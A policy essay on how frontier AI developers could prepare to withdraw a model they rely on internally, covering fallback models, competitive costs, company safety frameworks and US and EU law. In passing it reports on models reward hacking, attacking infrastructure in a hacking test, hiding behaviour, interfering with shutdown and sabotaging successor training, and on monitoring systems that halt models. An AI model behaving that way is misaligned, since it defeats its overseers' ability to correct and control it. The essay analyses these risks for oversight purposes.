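| An open-weight model on the developer's own hardware | Public data, and perhaps text generated by the developer's models | Weaker performance, and little knowledge of how its makers trained it |
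| A competitor's model, run by the competitor | Public data and common training methods | A rival handles private code and can cut off access |

For most developers, the open-weight model is probably the most practical of the three alternatives to a predecessor. Private code stays inside the company, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But the developer would be giving a model built by outsiders access to its most valuable secrets. The Stack points out that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, was developed in China. Running it locally keeps its makers from seeing the data, but it could still have learned in training to insert security flaws into certain kinds of code. An American developer would also have to explain to its government why a Chinese model was working on its systems.

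These risks are easier to manage for a narrow task. A model that analyses attack logs on an isolated machine can do little damage, whereas hundreds of coding agents need to read and change much of the company's code. The developer could use the outside model for security response and monitoring other agents, and keep the predecessor for coding, with a person or the outside model checking its changes. Greenberg Traurig warns that switching models can raise questions about data handling and validation, so the developer would need to approve this arrangement in advance.

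A different origin also doesn't help against flaws that most advanced models share, such as reward hacking (gaming a task to get a higher score), which OpenAI notes is general among current frontier models. For these flaws, changing the model's surroundings may work better than replacing the model. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold. This result comes from one kind of test, and a model that deliberately hides its behaviour might respond differently. But the result suggests that a developer could sometimes use a flawed predecessor safely by restricting it more tightly than usual.

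### Whether competitors would pull ahead

Any reserve uses time or chips that a competitor could put into its next model. In the examples above, the small chip reserve takes about half a lab-day a year, the drills 1.5 and the unaided practice about 0.1. If 20 of the 2,000 technical staff also work full-time on the register, the access controls and the tests for both models, that takes another 2.5 lab-days. Altogether, the developer loses nearly five lab-days a year, or about 2% of its output. A one-month lead over a rival that takes no such measures would shrink by almost a quarter in a year.

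So the objection has some force, and counting only output, the measures might lose more than they save. In a 20-day halt, a developer loses 7.8 fewer lab-days with a working fallback than with no AI. For the measures to break even, the chance of a halt in which they made that difference would have to be roughly 60% each year. The chance is probably lower, since OpenAI and Anthropic both managed with older models in 2026 without any known preparation of this kind.

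But that comparison leaves out the measures' main purpose, which is to let the developer withdraw a model when it should, on much weaker evidence than it would need without a fallback. The comparison also overstates the extra work. Tools that work with several models save time at every upgrade, and narrow access controls are good security anyway. A developer worried about rivals could start with those two measures and limit its drills to one block a year.

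Even if a company's guardrails prevent misaligned behaviour, it can lose a model for other reasons, as Anthropic learned from the June order. Some companies may still think they won't need a halt. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

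O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the competitive disadvantage of withdrawing a model. Shipowners insure one another through clubs that pool large losses, and AI companies could set up a similar fund to compensate a member that has to pull a model. The fund would need rules to stop members from taking more risks because others share the losses. Payments would replace lost revenue better than lost research time, although a developer could use the money to rent extra chips and catch up.

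## What company policies and laws require

Preparing for the loss of a model is so far voluntary. Frontier developers' safety policies and the laws of California, New York and the European Union all address internal use of models, but they mainly require developers to assess its risks, add safeguards and report. A developer could probably satisfy all of them without a working fallback model.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

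Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on December 2, 2026. The policy has a table of capability thresholds, with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The company expects it to apply first to models that major AI companies use extensively themselves, since those models could interfere with the training of their successors. Heavy reliance is part of the definition, but at this threshold Anthropic plans only to publish Risk Reports describing the model's capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that the industry also restrict models internally and review their code to reduce opportunities for sabotage.

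Another threshold covers automated research. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At the doubled rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold, because two ninefold gains multiply to 81.

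Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended prospectus, where the company bases this finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged that its new Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

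Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to use its models any less. Under the policy, the company will run ambitious security projects, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its attempts to break its safeguards, and publish the results subject to outside review. It will also keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Using AI to search the logs is sensible, but it gives the company another important job that depends on a model. OpenAI is moving in the same direction, since it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

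Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require one. Its remaining promises to delay development depend on what competitors are doing. They cover "highly capable" models, a term the automated-research threshold is meant to match.

Outside reviewers have questioned how well Anthropic can tell when it reaches the threshold. In its August Risk Report, the company rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, now that its best task-based tests are saturated, with scores too high to reveal much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but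 considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's review of the February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was more critical and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case.

If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic crossed the threshold nearly four months before announcing it. The late announcement would have delayed some safeguards and outside scrutiny, but not a withdrawal, because the policy doesn't require one.

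### OpenAI's missing rules for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second version, from April 2025, has two levels for each, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

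OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, concludes that a model with High hacking skills probably needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it internally at large scale. But OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level.

That omission began to matter on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking skills. OpenAI had to work out many of the rules while already restricting the model. For example, it extended mandatory monitoring from reinforcement learning and evaluations to any use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported later that month that the company was rewriting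 the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In late September, OpenAI was also still writing a framework for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to stop its models. The system tracks every research workload running a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models if the system itself fails. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for raising an alert and another 30 for ruling out a false alarm, so reaching the decision to intervene could take an hour.

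Control Room lists running jobs, which is close to the register of model uses that would make a withdrawal easier to plan. But the list doesn't show who needs the results or whether an older model could produce them. OpenAI also built the system voluntarily and could presumably remove it at any time.

### Google DeepMind and models that resist shutdown

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses a different obstacle to withdrawal, which is that models might "interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". The quotation comes from Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment*, which mistakenly attributes this version to OpenAI.

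When Google DeepMind introduced that version in September 2025, it also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In these reviews, the company must show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The reviews take place before a model is widely used, and they don't establish whether the company could do without the model a year later.

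### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both became law in late 2025, with nearly identical rules on internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, who reviewed the laws as they stood in January 2026, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review these assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". The laws differ more in how they help regulators find out about problems.

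| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary of internal-use risks | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | With the Department of Financial Services, renewed every two years |
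| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None |

None of these provisions requires a developer to be able to withdraw a model. But if a developer described a fallback plan in its published framework, the plan might become binding. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the laws require developers to carry out their plans for internal risks as well as write them. That could make companies reluctant to promise much. Anthropic and OpenAI already separate their legal duties from voluntary practices. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them.

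Neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to how many people use a model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. Frontier developers would have trouble arguing that they fall below any reasonable limit. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it uses its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. The definition matters more for determining when a model's use becomes extensive. A model may start with ten testers and have a thousand users two months later, without anyone making a decision that would obviously trigger a review.

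### Whether the EU could order an internal withdrawal

The EU's AI Act probably covers much internal use of AI systems, though lawmakers wrote it mainly with products in mind. Kwon and Casper, drawing on the legal study *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, note that under the Act a company can put an AI system into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but they argue that the exemption shouldn't cover a model that helps develop commercial products.

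The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, apply once a company places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A coding agent with access to company tools seems to fit this description. The recital excludes some purely internal uses, but states that models with systemic risk, the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts have not yet tested how far this reaches.

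Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. These terms are a poor fit for a model that only its developer uses, because there are no customers to recall it from. The Act also defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means taking back or disabling a system that the provider has made available to others.

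The same article may give the Commission another way to restrict such a model, by letting it ask for measures to reduce a serious systemic risk. Those measures could include limiting internal use. The Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers the model, then carry out an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. The developer could dispute both steps while it kept using the model. Even if the Commission won, its power to demand a withdrawal wouldn't oblige the developer to prepare for one. The US order against Anthropic in June showed how quickly a government can make such a demand.

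Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and update their detailed report on the model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools. But that report is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents.

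### What regulators cannot see

A regulator can't judge whether a company could give up a model if it doesn't know the model exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to show that a system falls under the law, but often can't demand that information until they have shown this. New York's register solves part of the problem by identifying developers, though not the models they use.

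A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful system internally for years while violating the bill's duty to cooperate, and that regulators might learn of it only from a whistleblower.

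Regulators may also receive information that is out of date. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it daily and connecting it to more tools. Each change may be too small to count as material under the company's own criteria, but by March the model can do much more. Dependence could grow in the same gradual way, even if the model doesn't change, as more teams build their work around it. The quarterly summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither state's law provides a way to verify them.

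In its guide to risk reporting, IAPS proposes a single format for the internal-use reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code require from developers. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model was safe to deploy. It could usually limit the reporting to its most capable or riskiest model. It would report most signs of insider threats, such as signs that an employee might misuse the model, to regulators confidentially.

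A common format would save work and make companies easier to compare. But a report that justifies starting to use a model doesn't address whether the company could stop using it, and the developer writes that report when it relies on the model least.

### How close the disclosure proposals come to dependence

Most proposals ask developers to disclose what a model can do, what it has access to and how they control it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment, and one possible answer was "no formal risk management requirements". It also asked whether outsiders had finished their tests by then. One response was that they had finished only some of them, and another was that they had finished after staff already had broad access. Both questions concern deploying a model rather than withdrawing it.

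Some researchers come closer to addressing how a developer would withdraw a model it relies on. A disclosure based on the privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues focus on would show a regulator which jobs might stop if the model were withdrawn, but it would also need to list what could take over those jobs. The disaster resilience plans that Stix and colleagues recommend could also include a fallback.

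Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could begin when a system "performs consequential work the organization relies on". A company could then no longer avoid a rule by describing a heavily used model as an experiment. But regulators would have to take the company's word for how much it relied on the model. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it would not cover a small model with one crucial job.

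### A duty to show that withdrawal is feasible

A law could go further and require developers that use a model extensively to show that they can manage without it. For example, once a year they might have to switch their most important processes to a fallback within a set time and show that the results were still good enough.

The best argument for such a duty is that the developer bears the burden of preparing while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model will cause society harm equivalent to 10,000 lab-days, that the developer would bear a tenth of that harm, and that a 20-day halt would prevent it. By halting, the developer avoids an expected loss of 5 lab-days. In the worked example, a developer that halts without any AI loses 10.5 lab-days, so an unprepared developer keeps the model running. A working fallback reduces that loss to 2.7 lab-days,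 so a prepared developer halts the model.

Society saves about 47 lab-days on balance when the fallback makes the halt possible, but the developer gains only 2.3. In the earlier example, the preparations take nearly five lab-days a year. They are therefore worthwhile for society if such a case comes up about once in ten years, but for the developer only if about two come up each year. The inputs are invented, but the gap will be wide whenever most of the harm falls on outsiders.

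A legal duty to prepare would also weaken the objection that preparation helps rivals, because it would apply to every company under the same law. The law would not cover companies elsewhere, so an American developer could still fall somewhat behind a Chinese one.

Compliance would be easier to verify than most claims about AI risk. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold, even after Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. By contrast, an inspector could watch a developer switch models and see whether the monitoring of its training runs keeps working. Judging whether research suffers would be harder, but no harder than estimating uplift, which the companies already try to do.

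### Secrecy, cost and plans on paper

Developers would have good reason to keep a full account of their dependence secret, because it would show competitors how they organise their research and attackers which systems would fail together. Kwon and Casper take this concern seriously, because information can leak from a regulator through a security breach or become public under transparency laws. They note that other industries have found ways to protect trade secrets during inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, stations inspectors at nuclear plants, where they have real-time access to monitoring data.

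METR's work at Anthropic offers a precedent within the AI industry. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that there were redactions. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public still has to trust METR's judgement. An inspector could publish more about a withdrawal test, because the time a company takes to switch models reveals little about how it trains them.

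The resources such a rule would require are a stronger objection. In the earlier example, the preparations take about 2% of a developer's output, and the government would need secure facilities and inspectors who understand the systems. A rule that covered every AI company would burden small ones whose models pose little danger. A rule limited to frontier developers would affect few companies, but a 2% loss of research would hurt those companies most.

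The most serious objection is that developers might meet the duty with tests that are too easy. They could test the processes that are easiest to switch, choose a quiet week, or have staff finish urgent work in advance. Safeguards can also fail without the company noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that are supposed to block dangerous chemical and biological requests. A fallback that nobody uses between annual tests could be broken for just as long before anyone notices.

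Unannounced tests and penalties would help regulators make companies maintain a good fallback. Kwon and Casper mention fines scaled to a company's revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company fixes its internal compliance, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent how the company uses AI. But regulators still can't make a company recognise when to switch to the fallback. A company might even cite a successful test as a reason to keep a suspect model running a little longer, since it could withdraw the model later.

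As a smaller first step, California and New York could ask developers to add a few lines to the quarterly summaries they already have to submit. Developers would say when they last operated without their newest model, for how long, and what stopped working. This would take little work for a company that holds such drills, but a company that doesn't would be embarrassed to say so. Hundreds of employees would know whether the answers were true, but SB 53 protects only some of them if they speak up, and the RAISE Act protects none.
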